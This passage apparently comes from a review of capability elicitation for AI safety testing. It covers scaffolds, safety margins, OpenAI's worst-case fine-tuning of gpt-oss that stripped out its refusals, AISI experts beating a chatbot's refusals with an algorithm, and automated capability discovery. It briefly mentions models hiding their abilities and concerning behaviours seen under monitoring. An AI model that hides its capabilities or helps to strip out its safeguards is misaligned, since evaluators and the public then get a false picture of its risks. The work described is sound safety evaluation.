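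More elaborate scaffolds don't always improve a model's results. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sceptics suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held the models back. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those scaffolds with the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, practically a tie, and Codex beat METR's other scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the estimate. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a nonexistent user, so a tool designed for conversation may be poorly suited to unattended tests.

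These results concern two models and one set of tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) makes the related point that a comparison between two models is unreliable when each team uses its own best scaffold, because the scaffolds may cause the difference.

### Allowing for what the tests missed

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduces a common unit for such improvements, the "compute-equivalent gain". If a web browser raises a model's score from 30% to 45%, and training the model with six times as much computing power would have raised it equally without the browser, then the browser's compute-equivalent gain is six.

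A 2023 review of published techniques estimated that most improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The review relied on other researchers' results, on models from 2023 and earlier. AISI's protocol still cites a range of five to twenty times, which matches the 2023 estimate and is probably not a new measurement. The newer studies by McFadyen and Wei report gains ranging from almost nothing to tens of benchmark points, so a single multiplier would be a poor guide to any particular task.

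METR (2024) recommends a safety margin because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and outsiders may improve it too, particularly if they steal the weights. Suppose a company considers a score of 60% on some test dangerous, and its model scores 52% after two months of elicitation that added 10 points. If another two months could add 10 more, the model is already too close to the limit. A model that scored 45% would still be five points below the limit after the same gain.

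Choosing the size of the margin is hard because past gains may not predict future ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why even fine-tuning can fall short. If a model does best with a strategy that no human would use, training it to imitate human solutions would not reveal its best performance. Experiments with planted capabilities measure how much a method recovers, but only for capabilities that researchers hid themselves. *The Elicitation Game* points out that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release.

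Some critics think current tests miss a great deal of what models can do. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, joelbkr argues that agents often get far less time and money than the people they are compared with. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. This difference in time may have been fair in April 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours, but it would be less fair for models that can keep working productively.

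### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and anyone with the skill can fine-tune the model. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried what a capable attacker might do before the company released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

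They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it in biology and computer security. It trained on specialist biology problems using a web browser, and on 264 computer security competition exercises using a command line and a browser.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. On one test, the released version scored zero only because it refused, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

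Security training made little difference. The model had never refused those exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as losing track of time, misusing tools and giving up too early. Other methods, including fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs, added at most four points.

In OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned models generally did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the biology model did about as well as o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

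Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their scaffolds simple, so gpt-oss's capabilities could exceed their worst-case estimate. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what those could do. This strengthens their other conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the dangers of existing open models. The training may have taught some of the biology skill rather than elicited it, but this hardly matters for judging the risk of a release, since an attacker could do the same training.

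### Searching without a list of tasks

OpenAI's researchers knew which two areas worried them. Finding a capability nobody has thought of requires a wider search, such as gradually giving more people access to the model.

Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies before it released similar models to the public. More than 40 other organisations had access, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Their main job was to find and fix flaws in their own software, but Anthropic promised to share what it learned. Like the 2020 beta, this arrangement gives a model to people with many different problems, who may report only their successes.

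Experts can probe a model more systematically. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four specialists at AISI trying to extract dangerous information from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm. An answer shows that the safeguards failed, but someone who knows the subject still has to check it, because a model that had refused to discuss a subject can still give a confident but wrong answer about it.

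Ordinary use of a model sometimes reveals what a short test misses. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. These behaviours were tendencies rather than new skills, but a one-day review could also miss a skill that depends on hours of work across many systems.

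Another approach is to automate the search. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The two could also be copies of the same model. The process repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind, with instructions and a way to mark the answers. It can make the task harder or easier after seeing how the subject does.
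2. Software finds the most similar earlier tasks, and the scientist discards its proposal if it isn't interestingly different from them.
3. The subject attempts the task several times.
4. The software records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a weakness if it fails consistently.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about 10 cents each. They included puzzles, programming, legal questions and creative writing. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks, many more unusual than GPT-4o's. The results therefore depend on the model running the search as well as the model being examined.

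To check for false discoveries, the researchers showed tasks and answers to people recruited online, who judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marks agreed fairly well with the human ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the software accepted wrong answers slightly too often. Agreement was lowest on the very difficult tasks, where a surprising capability is most likely to turn up.

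One published example shows how carefully such findings need to be checked. GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from drawings of its sides, and Lu, Hu and Clune present its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But on a natural reading, the puzzle has no correct answer because the drawings contradict each other. The front view shows a square four units high with a three-unit triangle on top, for a total height of seven units, while the side view is five units high.

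The other example is a supposed failure. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place. After the second step the sentence no longer contained "dog" in lower case, so a typical computer program following the same instructions would also have left "Dog" alone, although most people would call that a mistake. Hundreds of easily produced discoveries are useful as leads, but a person still needs to read the task itself for each one that matters.

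### Skills that nobody trained for

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known recent case of a developer reporting a capability it had not aimed for. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and the model's skill at finding software flaws arose from training in coding, reasoning and working independently.

An outside evaluation supports the claim that the skill is real. AISI first found that the model could complete one of its two simulated network attacks but not the other. It cautioned that the model had got stuck on a part of the second exercise unrelated to that exercise's speciality, and that the model's performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report that a later version became the first model to complete both attacks. This doesn't prove that the first version could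 have completed both with more tokens, because the model had changed.

How surprising the skill is depends on what "not trained for" means. It could mean that the developer did not intend any training exercise to teach security, or that the model never practised anything similar, which is very unlikely for a model trained heavily on code. A programmer who fixes a web form to handle strange input correctly often also closes a security hole. Finding such a hole and repairing an ordinary bug both require working out what a program actually does rather than what its author intended.

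The gpt-oss experiment makes the reported explanation more plausible. That model's security failures came mostly from poor time management, tool use and persistence, and training on 264 security exercises did little to correct them. Training a model to complete long programming jobs targets those weaknesses directly, so it could improve security work more than security exercises would.

This case differs from Shameem's because GPT-3 had no special training in programming, whereas Mythos Preview had intensive practice in a related skill. To measure that practice's effect, Anthropic would need to compare the model with a version that lacked it, giving both the same tools and token budgets. Without that comparison, the account shows that Anthropic did not set out to produce the skill, but it does not show that the skill was latent in the base model.

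### Requirements, and what ordinary users get

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could manage. They must also guard against models that hide their abilities, and leave a safety margin in case their elicitation is weak. The code also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties. It does not specify a number of attempts, a token budget or the size of the margin.

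The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework aims to measure the full capability that an adversary could extract from a model. For models with public weights, OpenAI says a rigorous assessment should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning.

Outsiders can judge such efforts only if evaluators describe them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) checks whether academic studies report details such as their tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and reasoning effort. It acknowledges that a disclosed prompting strategy can still be a bad one.

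A common objection is that this effort overstates what ordinary people get from a model. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) gives this objection some support. In one task, 119 of 297 participants copied the wording of their assignment into the AI system. More than a third of the participants who had earlier received guidance on how to specify their requests still did this.

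Results from heavy elicitation can also include successes that such users would never notice. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was right, even when the model could not identify which one. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Access also differs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms. The form for general use has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and security.

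The objection is right about typical use, but safety testers have to consider the most capable likely attacker. One evaluation can cover both cases if the evaluators report a range of results instead of a single score. AISI now treats capability as a curve that rises with the computing power available during use. The low end is closer to what a casual user gets, and the high end is closer to what a well-funded group could achieve.

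The gap between the two can also close quickly when a developer builds a good prompt into a tool, as Shameem did.
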